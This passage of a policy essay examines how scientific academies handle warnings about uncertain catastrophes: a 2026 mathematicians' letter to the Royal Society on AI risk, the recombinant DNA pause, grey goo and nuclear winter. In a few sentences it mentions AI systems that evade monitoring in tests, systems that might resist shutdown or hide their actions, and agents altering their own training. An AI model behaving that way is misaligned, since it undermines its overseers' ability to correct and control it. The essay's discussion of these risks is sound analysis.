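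The four dangers Kovalenko lists mostly involve people using AI to do harm. Loss of control is not among them, although Green announced the letter under a headline about existential risk. A declaration covering only those four dangers would have been mainly about misuse, which academies already find easier to discuss.

### No ties to AI companies

The signatories told Nurse that none of them had "any significant involvement with AI companies". Green complained that people often respond to talk of existential risk by asking whether it is "just hype from the AI companies". His answer was that mathematicians could see the speed of development "independently". The science writer Philip Ball does think it is hype, and argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry itself has imposed on the public the idea that AI could destroy humanity.

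This rule kept out Terence Tao, probably the letter's best-known supporter. It may also have kept out people who had seen more of the newest models than the signatories. The US academies' conflict-of-interest rule has the same drawback.

The word "significant" left room for judgement. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist and Fellow of the Royal Society, has never taken money from OpenAI. But he has contacts in its mathematics group and free access to its paid models, and OpenAI has sometimes let him try new ones a few days before release. Only a strict reading of the rule would exclude him.

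A mathematician who takes no money from AI companies still depends on them for information. OpenAI and Anthropic decide which results to announce, and outsiders do not always learn how many problems a model failed to solve. Anyone with the right training can check a published proof, but a list of successes can make progress look faster than it is. AI also threatens the work mathematicians have spent their lives learning to do, which might make them quicker than others to see an emergency.

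### From proofs to danger for humanity

Mathematicians are authorities on only the first part of the signatories' argument. They can judge whether a proof is correct, how hard the problem was and whether the solution contains a new idea. Many had also used AI models in their own work, so they could compare models from one month to the next.

By the end of November, it was hard to argue that the signatories had exaggerated the pace of AI progress in mathematics. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) recounts that on 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found by working with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers, had been unproven since 1859. Alpöge published a formal version the same day, in 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer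 check every step. *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists two versions of the Navier–Stokes problem and a conjecture by Paul Erdős among the other problems that mathematicians solved that year with substantial help from AI.

The inference from mathematics to other fields is weaker. In June 2026, mathematicians issued the Leiden Declaration, which said AI companies had a strong commercial incentive to overstate what their products could do. The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026) quotes its warning that publicity could "misleadingly use specific mathematical tasks" to measure reasoning in general. The declaration predates that summer's results, and the Riemann hypothesis is not an easy task chosen to make a model look good. But success in mathematics may be a poor guide to success in other fields.

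One reason is that a computer can check a proof. A developer can give a model huge numbers of problems, mark its attempts automatically and reward the correct ones. Hacking is similar, because a program either breaks into a test system or doesn't, and the US academies' cybersecurity consultation had already described rapid progress there. In biology, nobody can establish by computation alone whether a modified virus will spread. That takes laboratory work, where the US biology committee had found AI less helpful. Success at disinformation is hard even to define. The signatories' inference is therefore fairly strong for cyberattacks and much weaker for biological weapons. They would need security specialists and virologists to tell them this with any authority.

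A capable AI system is also not necessarily a harmful one. A system that can design a weapon becomes dangerous if somebody wants the weapon and can build it, or if the system acts against its operators' wishes. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is no evidence of either. Researchers can investigate whether a system would resist being switched off or hide its actions only by watching how AI agents behave.

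In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) is frank about how little even one of the world's best mathematicians may know about this subject. In early 2025, his main argument against extinction risk was that an AI system would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. He now counts his arguments from that time among those that make people who have studied the question roll their eyes. In October 2026, after reading more, he was still "far too uncertain" to argue for a particular view of the risk.

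Gowers thinks that mathematicians' training suits them to work on the problem. He joined the scientific advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which Jacob Tsimerman announced in early September after giving up mathematical research to work on AI safety. Tsimerman admits that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably achieve far more than better theory. But Gowers calculates that if mathematicians lowered the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives on average. That is a good reason for mathematicians to study extreme risk, but Nurse cannot use it to judge how large the risk is.

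Kovalenko does not mention what may be the best argument linking AI's mathematical ability to loss of control. Much AI research consists of mathematics and programming, so a system that can do original mathematics might also speed up the design of its successors, the danger that worried the AI company employees behind *Pacing the Frontier*. Mathematicians can judge whether AI can now do original research. But how much this would speed up AI development also depends on computing power and how many experiments researchers need to run, and the companies know more about both than mathematicians do.

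### The Royal Society's response

No reply from Nurse has come to light, and neither has a decision by the Society's Council, a public statement or a new working group. Nurse may have answered privately, and the Council may have discussed the letter in a closed meeting. Although eleven weeks is not long for a scientific academy to plan a study, it is a long time to leave a letter about an emergency without a public answer.

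The nearest thing to a response was the meeting "Mathematics in the age of AI", which Green and Jon Keating, another Oxford mathematician, convened at the Society's London headquarters on 29 October. Luckhurst describes a full room of about 300 scholars, with another 700 taking part online. Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* puts the online audience at more than 750. Green opened by saying that a golden age of mathematics was possible, "but much of what we value is under threat".

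Green was talking about mathematics. According to Plus Maths, he and Keating had called the meeting because of recent events in their field, and mathematicians had come to decide how to respond. The meeting included technical talk about number theory, and Luckhurst found the mood focused and not entirely gloomy. The Society, in a description that Number 10 reproduces, says the summary note covers views on how mathematics may change "and how the community might respond". Judging by these accounts, extreme risk was at most a minor theme. The Society has put a recording online, which would show whether any speaker raised it.

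The meeting therefore addressed the Fields medallists' concerns better than those of the 42 Fellows. Luckhurst thought it unclear whether the letter's signatories had had a conference in mind. Green had urged mathematicians to warn "loudly" about AI, but then helped to run a meeting about something else. Perhaps the Society did not want a day on existential risk. Or perhaps Green never suggested one, because two mathematicians can more easily organise a meeting about mathematics, or because he wanted to keep the two subjects apart.

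### Whether to declare an emergency

People declare an emergency when waiting for certainty would be too dangerous. Someone who thinks there is a serious chance of catastrophe within a few years does not need to know whether it is 5% or 10% before asking the government to prepare. A statement from Nurse would be much quicker than a study, and judging by 2026, AI could change enormously while a committee deliberated. Ministers would also find it much harder to ignore the national academy than 42 professors.

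The Society had already joined three other British academies in November 2023, after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in calling it "crucial" to address concerns about existential risk as well as AI's immediate effects (Academy of Medical Sciences, *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). This was only one phrase in a joint statement, far from declaring an emergency, but it shows that four academies could agree to mention the subject.

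However, the word "emergency" suggests that a danger is both near and well established. The surveys show that AI researchers' estimates of the risk differ far too much to support that. Even a justified warning would probably look like a mistake. If the true chance of catastrophe were 10%, nine times out of ten it would not happen, and ministers might then doubt the Society's next warning about a pandemic or the climate.

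Nurse also had no evidence from the Society itself to show a minister, because its earlier AI reports were mainly about how scientists use the technology. As a geneticist, he would have had to trust other people's judgement of AI. The 42 signatories were only about 2% of the Society's Fellows and Foreign Members. A declaration by the Society would have spoken for the rest too, and some of them surely disagree with the letter. The signatures don't show how many, because the letter was by and for mathematicians, and Fellows in other fields who shared their concern had no obvious place to sign.

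These are good reasons for Nurse not to have declared an emergency on the strength of one letter, but they are much less convincing as reasons to do nothing. The Society has taken no visible smaller step, though it could have published a reply setting out what its Fellows disagree about, asked computer scientists and security specialists to test the inference from mathematics to other fields, or set up a working group with a six-month deadline. It has the money for this and can choose its own subjects. None of these steps would have risked much of its authority, and the working group would have started to supply the missing study.

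### Reputation, consensus and the missing records

Since 16 September 2026, the Royal Society can no longer claim that nobody with standing has asked it to speak about extreme risk. But the mathematicians asked it to declare an emergency, whereas the scientists who wrote to the US academies about recombinant DNA in 1973 asked for a committee to study the issue, which is much easier to grant. The Society's silence about an emergency is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat a request to investigate loss of control.

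Fear for its reputation would explain what the Society has done in public. It hosted a popular meeting on a subject where it was unlikely to look foolish, and it published a note of other people's opinions. But it might have done the same if Nurse had found the evidence too thin, or if he had been waiting for the next Council meeting. The size of the audience at the popular meeting also showed that it met a real need.

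The need for consensus is a less direct explanation here than for a US committee, because the president or Council can speak without the agreement of every Fellow. If disagreement held Nurse back, he was probably worried about how other Fellows would react, and he would have had some reason to be. Gowers feared that mathematicians might become "bitterly divided" over the Fields medallists' declaration, which concerned only mathematics. A statement about the survival of humanity could divide a society of physicists, biologists, engineers and mathematicians at least as badly.

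Only internal records could show which of these considerations mattered. If the Council's minutes showed members objecting that mathematical results were poor evidence of danger, that would support the explanation based on evidentiary norms. Emails about likely headlines would suggest that concern for reputation mattered, and a draft statement that became weaker with each round of comments would suggest that the need for consensus did. The letter may also never have reached the Council's agenda. The 42 mathematicians could clear up part of this by publishing any reply they received from Nurse.

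## Earlier requests to academies: recombinant DNA and self-replicating nanomachines

Academies had answered questions about hypothetical hazards long before the Fellows wrote to Nurse. In 1973, biologists asked the US National Academy of Sciences about the dangers of joining DNA from different species, and a year later its committee asked scientists worldwide to postpone some of these experiments. In 2003, a British minister asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering about nanotechnology, amid public alarm about tiny machines that would multiply until they consumed all life on Earth. The two academies dismissed that danger and recommended precautions against nanoparticles instead.

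### The experiment Paul Berg put off

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms. In 1971, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to attach bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He hoped the virus would carry the genes into animal cells. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in his laboratory, also wanted to put DNA from the virus into bacteria. The obvious choice was E. coli, which biologists commonly grow in laboratories but which also lives in the human gut.

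Mertz described the plan that June at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Pollack feared for laboratory workers if tumour genes got into bacteria that can live inside people. Berg could not rule this out, so he postponed the experiment. The historian Yi (2025) argues that the Stanford plans both excited and frightened biomedical researchers.

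Scientists already had some evidence about SV40 because it had accidentally contaminated batches of polio vaccine. About 100 researchers reviewed this and other evidence in January 1973, according to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). Several million people had received the contaminated vaccine with no apparent change in cancer rates, and the researchers found no proof that any of the viruses they discussed caused cancer in humans. This was reassuring about SV40 itself, but nobody knew what bacteria carrying its genes would do.

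Meanwhile, the technique was becoming much easier. A newly discovered enzyme left "sticky" ends on the DNA it cut, and these would attach to any other DNA cut with the same enzyme. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen used it to combine two plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. Each plasmid had a gene for resistance to a different antibiotic. When Boyer described the work at a conference in New Hampshire in June 1973, somebody called out, "Now we can combine any DNA."

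### From a letter to a pause

Two researchers asked the conference's chairs, Maxine Singer of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Dieter Söll of Yale, to make time to discuss the hazards. The discussion lasted about half an hour on the final morning, and the participants still there voted to write to the academy. In what appears to be a draft of the letter to its president, Philip Handler, Singer and Söll (1973) warned that scientists might create viruses "with biological activity of unpredictable nature". They suggested a committee that could recommend action or guidelines "should that seem necessary", which left the academy free to conclude that no action was needed.

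Handler acknowledged the letter within days and consulted the academy's council in August. He then passed the matter to the Assembly of Life Sciences, part of the National Research Council. Paul Marks, who chaired its medical division, supported a study, though he was as worried about "unreasonably gloomy predictions" as about the hazards. Singer suggested Berg as chair. The academy acted without a government request, and Berg picked the other members himself, which the academies' current procedure would not allow.

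Berg brought six colleagues together at MIT on 17 April 1974. By his account, the geneticist Norton Zinder told the others that if they had any guts, they would tell people not to do the experiments. They decided to do so, and Time's *Doomsday* describes that decision as the first such attempt at self-policing since 1939, when physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that Germany might use.

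In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists everywhere, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new kinds of antibiotic resistance or the ability to make new toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. They also urged caution about putting other animal DNA into bacteria, asked the NIH to study the hazards and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. The eleven signatories wrote as an academy committee, with the endorsement of the Assembly of Life Sciences.

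### Why the committee acted without proof of harm

The committee had evidence for several of the steps that could lead to harm. Researchers had already put toad DNA into E. coli, and the bacteria had copied it. E. coli could exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease, and some viruses caused tumours in animals. But nobody had shown that the altered bacteria would survive outside a laboratory, spread from person to person or make anyone ill. The signatories admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

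They acted anyway because several groups were already planning such experiments. A pause would delay some worthwhile research if the fear was groundless, but if it was justified, a bacterium could spread through the human population and nobody would be able to remove it. Waiting for proof of the danger also made little sense, since getting that proof might have required someone to do the dangerous experiments.

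The request was also limited to two types of experiment, and it applied only until scientists had either assessed the hazards better or found ways to keep the organisms from spreading. Most biologists could carry on with their work. Many scientists protested, but *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that everyone observed the pause.

This is strong evidence that academies sometimes speak about a hazard before they have seen it happen. But the feared harm was an epidemic or an increase in cancer, so nobody on the committee had to defend a claim about human extinction.

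### Asilomar and the rules that followed

The international meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. The academy sponsored it, and two federal agencies funded it. There were 155 participants, 21 of them journalists, according to *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues. The organisers mainly invited scientists who were doing or planning recombinant DNA research, along with experts on its hazards.

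The participants argued for more than three days. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to end the pause without detailed restrictions. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, asked whether anybody believed the work carried absolutely no hazard. He also promoted "biological containment", which meant using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

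Containment made agreement easier because the scientists could require stronger barriers for the experiments that worried them more, without settling exactly how dangerous each one was. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* lists four levels of containment. At the lowest, researchers wear laboratory coats and don't eat at the bench. At the highest, they work behind air locks, shower on the way out and use rigorously tested, weakened organisms. The conference still deferred a few experiments, including those with DNA from highly dangerous organisms.

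Only four or five people voted against the provisional statement, but they included Watson and Cohen, who had both signed the 1974 letter, and the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, had written a minority report calling for stricter rules on animal viruses, and his panel moved towards his position a day later. The academy still approved the final statement that May.

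Fear of outside control also encouraged agreement. On the evening before the vote, lawyers told the scientists about liability for accidents and suggested that even the secretary of labour might gain authority over their research. Fredrickson, who later ran the NIH and dealt with the political fallout, writes that the scientists resolved to unite and finish the job themselves.

An NIH committee adopted the provisional statement the next day as interim rules for federally funded laboratories, and the NIH issued full guidelines in July 1976. For some experiments, researchers had to use a strain of E. coli so weak that, on average, only one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

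### Was the alarm justified?

Over the next twenty years, researchers carried out millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health. Berg and Singer concede that those who had seen no risk now appear to have been right. Strict rules cannot be the main reason for this record, because the NIH began to relax them substantially at the end of 1978 and most of the experiments were unregulated by 1995.

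Critics also complained that the Asilomar conference had neglected available evidence. The British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson and a colleague had presented experiments suggesting that the standard laboratory strain of E. coli was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. Fredrickson answers that one working group had considered how unlikely an epidemic was, but the debate moved too fast for people to absorb its calculations. In 1977, another conference dismissed the danger from this strain.

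Anderson may have identified one reason for the mistake. During the debate, he asked members of the group working on plasmids to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that cause epidemics, and they admitted they had too little. A shortage of relevant specialists may therefore have made the biologists more alarmed than they needed to be. Similarly, academy committees that lack AI safety specialists will not necessarily underestimate the danger.

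Berg and Singer reply that scientists benefited from being open and cautious. Because biologists had taken the danger seriously, officials accepted guidelines that the NIH could relax as it learned more, and Congress never passed a restrictive law. Berg and Singer were defending their own decisions, but their argument is good. A temporary pause on two types of experiment was reasonable when nobody could predict how the new organisms would behave.

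Other people thought the rules were too weak. According to the National Library of Medicine, the biologist Robert Sinsheimer called the NIH guidelines inadequate. Singer replied in a letter that the guidelines were "quite stringent" and that they gave good reason to believe dangerous organisms would not escape.

Critics also objected that the organisers had left the ethics of altering plants, animals and people off the agenda. Berg and Singer answer that this was deliberate, because the conference had too little time and such uses were speculative and a long way off. The organisers were, however, willing to speculate about the hazards of experiments that were ready to go.

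Science for the People, a group that included molecular biologists, made a more basic objection in an open letter to the conference. The group did not believe the field could regulate itself wisely and wanted the public involved in the decisions. The conference never formally discussed the letter. Towns, states and Congress soon took up the question, and the NIH director feared "a maze of conflicting local restrictions", according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. In *Philip Handler on recombinant DNA research*, the academy's president reluctantly concludes that a federal law is inevitable, but views "with great alarm" any law that would let officials decide what scientists may study.

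The dispute was hard on the people who had started it. Distillations, a history of science magazine, describes a television interview from around 1977 in which Berg declined to say whether he had any regrets. But he shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1980, and the academy remained the government's main source of scientific advice. The academy had put its name to a warning about a danger that turned out to be negligible, without lasting damage to its authority. It probably helped that the committee had admitted how little it knew, because the academy would have had much more to explain if the committee had said an epidemic was likely.

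### Grey goo

Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials and devices at the scale of billionths of a metre. In the 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined tiny machines that could assemble almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. A machine that copied itself every 1,000 seconds would have more than 68 billion descendants after ten hours if it never ran out of material. Drexler used the name "grey goo" for an out-of-control mass of these machines consuming all living things.

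Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey*, about a swarm of escaped nanomachines, brought the idea to a much wider audience. In spring 2003, reports linked Prince Charles to the idea. According to Prost (2004), a French embassy bulletin in *Nanosciences et nanotechnologies*, the prince had read the novel and raised the possibility that grey goo would wipe out life on Earth. Charles later wrote in the Independent on Sunday that he had never used the expression "grey goo" and regarded such machines as science fiction.

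In June 2003, the science minister, Lord Sainsbury, asked the two British academies to study nanotechnology. HM Government's *Response to the Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering Report* (2005) explains that he wanted them to identify its "opportunities and uncertainties" as a basis for public discussion and for regulation that addressed people's concerns. He did not name self-replicating machines, but his request was broad enough to include them.

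The minister may have hoped for a reassuring answer. The campaign group Corporate Watch (2004), in a hostile account of his motives, claimed that he wanted to "park" the controversy by having eminent scientists declare the technology safe, and that this backfired because the report supported some of the critics' concerns. A member of the working group, writing in Physics World, called the report an independent study that provided "a welcome dose of common sense".

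### How the academies set the machines aside

The academies published their report in July 2004. The working group discussed grey goo mainly in a short annex. It had found no peer-reviewed evidence that self-replicating nanomachines were possible, and no interest in building them among mainstream scientists or companies. It also noted that Drexler had backed away from the scenario and was arguing that factories could use nanotechnology without machines that roamed free and copied themselves.

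Chemists had also raised physical objections. Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering a form of carbon, argued in a public dispute with Drexler that a machine could not place atoms one at a time. He said that because its fingers would be made of atoms, they would be too thick to work in such a small space and would stick to whatever they picked up. Drexler replied that living cells already contain machinery that assembles molecules precisely.

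None of this proved grey goo impossible. Bacteria show that something very small can copy itself, and the lack of published research may only mean that few people had tried to build a machine that does. But nobody knew how to make such a machine, and nobody in the working group's field was trying to, so there was no experiment to stop and nothing for a regulator to inspect. The working group had good reasons to tell the government to worry about something else. More than twenty years later, nobody has built a self-replicating nanomachine.

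The academies were much more concerned about nanoparticles, which companies were already putting into products such as sunscreen. The Royal Society's page for *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004) describes an "immediate need for research" on how these particles might affect people and the environment. Scientists knew that fine particles in polluted air damage health, and they worried that some long, thin nanotubes might behave like asbestos, but they had little evidence about most manufactured nanoparticles.

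The working group nevertheless recommended that factories and laboratories treat nanoparticles as if they were hazardous. It wanted companies not to release free nanoparticles into the environment, for instance to clean up polluted soil, until research had shown that the benefits outweighed the risks. It also wanted regulators to treat the nanoparticle form of a familiar chemical as a new substance, and independent scientists to check nanoparticle ingredients before companies used them in consumer products.

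These were precautions against a harm that was still largely conjectural. Like Berg's committee, the academies did not require proof of injury before recommending action. They did require that the suspected source of harm already exist, and that there be a plausible account of how it might hurt someone.

### Why one request led to restraint and the other to dismissal

Four circumstances were very different in the two cases, and AI resembles neither case exactly.

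| | Recombinant DNA, 1973–1975 | Self-replicating nanomachines, 2003–2004 | Loss of control over AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who raised the alarm? | Biologists in the field | Mainly a novelist and the press, using an engineer's idea | AI researchers, company employees and scientists in other fields |
| Was the work already possible? | Yes, and several groups were planning it | No, and nobody knew how to do it | Capable agents exist, but no catastrophic loss of control has happened |
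| Could the experts stop it? | Yes, at least for some months | There was nothing to stop | Company leaders or governments could, but most academy members could not |
| What would a warning cost? | Delays to the biologists' own research, and a risk of regulation | Credibility | Credibility for academies, and possibly a great deal of money for companies |

The source of the alarm affected how seriously academies took it. As Berg later emphasised, scientists had raised the concerns about recombinant DNA, not politicians, religious groups or journalists. These scientists understood the technique and had an obvious interest in continuing to use it, so Handler had little reason to suspect exaggeration. In 2003, scientists could treat grey goo as an exaggerated story. A scientist who endorsed it would have looked foolish, while the academies could expect credit from other scientists for dismissing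 it.

However, who raised the alarm probably mattered less than whether anybody could do the experiment. If a novelist had been the first to worry about bacteria carrying tumour genes, biologists would still have had Boyer's results to check. If a group of chemists had written to the Royal Society about self-replicating machines in 2003, the working group would still have found no design to assess.

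A public appeal was worthwhile in 1974 because the scientists making it had power in their field. The field was small, its leaders knew one another, and most American laboratories depended on NIH money, which the agency could withdraw from anyone who broke the rules. Several signatories were planning or doing the work, so they too were giving something up. Without that power, the committee might have produced an ordinary report on the hazards, and somebody might have done the experiments while it deliberated.

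### What this means for AI

AI meets the conditions for taking a warning seriously better than self-replicating nanomachines did. Like the biologists of 1973, some of the people warning about AI, including Hinton and Bengio, helped create the technology, though the 42 Fellows who wrote to Nurse only use it. AI systems also already exist, and companies sell them.

An academy could therefore not dismiss loss of control by reusing the arguments of 2004. Researchers have published many studies of AI systems that pursue unintended goals or evade monitoring in tests. Companies are spending enormous sums on more autonomous systems, whereas none was trying to build a self-replicating nanomachine. Hinton became more worried about his field as it advanced, while Drexler played down the danger he had made famous. A committee might still conclude that catastrophe is very unlikely, but it would need to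 examine current systems and explain what prevents them from causing one.

The case for restraint has a large gap, though, because the mathematicians and biologists in an academy cannot pause an AI company's experiments as molecular biologists could pause their own. Even *Pacing the Frontier*, which came from company employees, appeals to the US government, which suggests that the employees did not expect to slow the industry by themselves. A company that paused alone might lose customers and staff to a competitor, and no agency funds the leading AI companies the way the NIH funded American biology.

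Financial interests would also make it harder to appoint a committee like Berg's today. Most of its members were academics with no company to protect, although Stanford applied for a patent on Boyer and Cohen's method in November 1974, four months after both men had asked other scientists to hold off on some experiments. The US academies' conflict-of-interest rule would keep many leading AI researchers off such a committee, and the remaining members could not promise to halt any research.

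An academy that can't enforce a pause could still borrow from the 1974 letter. It could name a few kinds of AI work that seem unusually dangerous, such as letting agents change their own training without human review, and say what evidence would make the work acceptable. Companies might ignore the list, but governments would have specific activities to consider.

For the biologists, as for AI researchers now, some of the experiments that seemed most dangerous were also the most likely to show whether the danger was real. Weakened bacteria let the biologists learn at much lower risk. AI researchers can test agents on isolated computers, but a test with a weak model may not show what a stronger one would do. AI researchers also have less time. The NIH kept its strict rules for more than two years while biologists gathered evidence, and several generations of AI models now appear in two years.

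## Uncertain catastrophe in consensus reports: nuclear winter and sea-level rise

Expert panels have had to rely mostly on models when writing consensus reports on nuclear winter and sea-level rise. Biologists could test many of their fears about recombinant DNA in a sealed laboratory, but nobody can test whether a nuclear war would darken the sky over half the planet, and by the time scientists have watched an ice sheet collapse, it will be too late to prevent it. In 1985, a US academy committee estimated how much smoke a nuclear war would produce and warned of severe effects. In 2007, the UN's climate panel left the least understood part of sea-level rise out of its main figures.

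### A nuclear war on paper

Nuclear winter is the hypothesis that smoke from burning cities would block so much sunlight that whole continents would cool. The chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks drew attention to the smoke in 1982. Early the next year, the US Department of Defense asked the academies what a nuclear war would do to the atmosphere. Its Defense Nuclear Agency paid for the resulting study, the National Research Council's *The Effects on the Atmosphere of a Major Nuclear Exchange* (1985). The department was asking directly about a conjectural hazard, and it wanted numbers as far as current knowledge allowed.

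The National Research Council appointed a committee of 18, including two retired vice admirals and a scientist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Birks was also on the committee, as were Richard Turco and Brian Toon, who co-authored the best-known calculation of nuclear winter. By contrast, nobody on the academies' committees on machine-learning safety or AI and biology was known mainly for work on loss of control.

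The committee first had to define a hypothetical war. In the National Academies' chapter *The Baseline Nuclear Exchange*, the United States and the Soviet Union explode about 25,000 nuclear weapons, half of what they had, with the force of 6.5 billion tons of TNT. Almost a quarter of that force hits the 1,000 largest urban areas of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, because military and economic targets are there. The committee considered this neither the most likely war nor the worst one. It saw no need to explain how the war would start and did not estimate how likely a war was, so it could study the consequences without first settling an argument about Soviet intentions.

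### How three uncertain numbers become a very uncertain one

Only two nuclear weapons have ever exploded over cities, and together they had less than a hundred-thousandth of the force of the imaginary war. The committee therefore built its estimate from parts. It multiplied the area that would burn by the amount of fuel on each square metre, the share of that fuel that would burn and the weight of smoke from each kilogram burned. It then varied three of the four numbers for cities:

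| Urban fires | Low | Baseline | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area burned (square kilometres) | 125,000 | 250,000 | 375,000 |
| Fuel per square metre (kilograms) | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Share of fuel that burns | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Smoke as a share of the burned fuel's weight | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Total smoke (million tonnes) | about 20 | 150 | 450 |

Each of the three low values is half its baseline value, a modest difference for something nobody has measured, but together they reduce the smoke to an eighth. The high estimate is three times the baseline because the area is 50% larger and the smoke per kilogram doubles. Forest fires added 30 million tonnes to the baseline, with a range from zero to 200 million. The National Research Council therefore put the total at 180 million tonnes, with a plausible range of 20 to 650 million.

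The committee also listed wider uncertainties. The figures for the burned area, the average amount of fuel and the smoke from each kilogram might each be wrong by a factor of up to three, and the share of fuel that burns might be wrong by a factor of two. Multiplying these gives a factor of 54, so cities might produce anything from 3 million to 8 billion tonnes of smoke. The top of that range is impossible, however, because it doubles the share of fuel that burns from 75% to 150%.

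The committee warned against multiplying the factors like this, because most of them are unrelated and unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. Suppose there is a 90% chance that each of three independent numbers is within a factor of two of its baseline. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the product is a factor of about 3.3 either way, rather than the factor of eight you get by multiplying the extremes. For the baseline of 150 million tonnes, that would be roughly 45 to 500 million. The committee didn't publish a range of this kind because it had no good evidence of how likely the different values were. Its range of 20 to 650 million tonnes shows what follows from plausible assumptions, but doesn't measure the chance that the true value lies outside it.

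### From smoke to cold

In the baseline case, smoke would absorb about 90% of the sunlight over the northern hemisphere, so tripling the smoke could not make the days much darker, though the darkness would last longer. But according to the National Academies' chapter *Atmospheric Effects and Interactions*, the effects would weaken rapidly below about 40 to 50 million tonnes of smoke. The bottom of the committee's range was well under that, so its own figures allowed for a war without a nuclear winter.

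Knox (1984) circulated the committee's summary to colleagues at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, in *The Prepared Release Statement from the NAS Study*. According to the summary, computer simulations suggested that a summer war might lower average temperatures in the interior of northern continents by as much as 10 to 25°C. Coasts would cool much less. A winter war might change temperatures in the same zone very little, because there is less sunlight to lose, but places further south would still become much colder. The committee said it could not estimate the most probable change.

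The report stated its main conclusion in an unusual, conditional form: there was a "clear possibility" of severe effects across much of the northern temperate zone, and perhaps beyond, unless one or more of the effects turned out to be near the mild end of its range or the committee had overlooked something that would reduce the damage. The committee refused to endorse any specific figure with confidence, but readers could still tell what it feared and what would have to be true for it to be wrong.

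Some reviewers had wanted the committee to say much less because they thought people would misunderstand even heavily qualified numbers. Some of them suggested that the only valid conclusion was that nobody could yet calculate the effects. The committee answered that so many lives were at stake that it might be unwise to wait for a strong scientific case. It also worried that readers would mistake a report without conclusions for a refutation of nuclear winter. Finally, it argued that putting numbers on each step would help researchers identify which uncertainties mattered most.

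According to the Livermore memo, Knox thought the committee had played down the uncertainty about smoke from fires, though he was relieved that the report was as good as it was. He may have had a point about forests. *Smoke production from multiple nuclear explosions in nonurban areas*, a paper in Science, estimated much less smoke from wildland fires than earlier studies had. Even at its seasonal peak, the estimated smoke was a tenth or less of the amount needed to block most sunlight. But forests supplied only a sixth of the committee's baseline smoke, so removing them would have left 150 million tonnes.

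Later modeling suggested first that the cooling would be milder, then that it would last longer. In a 1986 article in Foreign Affairs, the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider argued that improved simulations had shown the most apocalyptic predictions to be very improbable, though the effects could still be serious. Since 2007, researchers using newer climate models have found that smoke could stay in the upper atmosphere for years, but others doubt that enough smoke would rise that high. Because the committee had called its findings interim, these revisions did little damage to its credibility.

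The report does not cover human extinction. The Defense Department had not asked about radioactive fallout or the effects on living things and society, and the committee left them out. The committee expected far more people to survive the explosions than to die in them, and it called for a separate study of how the cold would affect the survivors. The case therefore shows that an academy committee will use models to estimate a catastrophic change in the environment, but it does not show that a committee will estimate how many people the change would kill.

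### Why an earlier academy report missed the smoke

The academies had studied the worldwide effects of nuclear war once before, in 1975. That committee worried mainly about the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. According to Atomic Archive's *Worldwide Effects of Nuclear War*, it concluded that a war with 10 billion tons of explosive force might destroy 30% to 70% of the ozone over the northern hemisphere. So the academies were willing to publish an alarming estimate of something nobody had seen. But the 1975 report missed the mechanism that dominated the next one, because nobody had yet recognised how important smoke would be.

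Greater boldness would not have fixed this omission. A committee can leave out a catastrophe because its members are too cautious to mention it or because they don't know how it would happen, and the report may look the same either way. AI researchers have already described several ways people could lose control of a system, so a committee could not claim to be unaware of the general idea, but it might well miss the particular route that turned out to matter.

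### Forty years later, fewer numbers

Congress ordered a new study in the National Defense Authorization Act for 2021, the same law in which it requested the report on AI and work. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons, paid for it. The academies published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* in June 2025. Their task covered the environmental, social and economic effects of several kinds of nuclear war over periods from weeks to decades, but again excluded radioactive fallout.

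The committee described four scenarios, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 nuclear explosions. It noted that many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of large weapons, far more than countries now have, and that some had assumed an attacker would use its whole arsenal when about half was more likely. It traced the effects of the explosions through fire, smoke, climate and ecosystems to food supplies and society, and listed what scientists did not know at each step. Scientists know particularly little about how modern cities burn. Building materials have changed since the Second World War, and nobody knows how well fire brigades could work after a nuclear attack.

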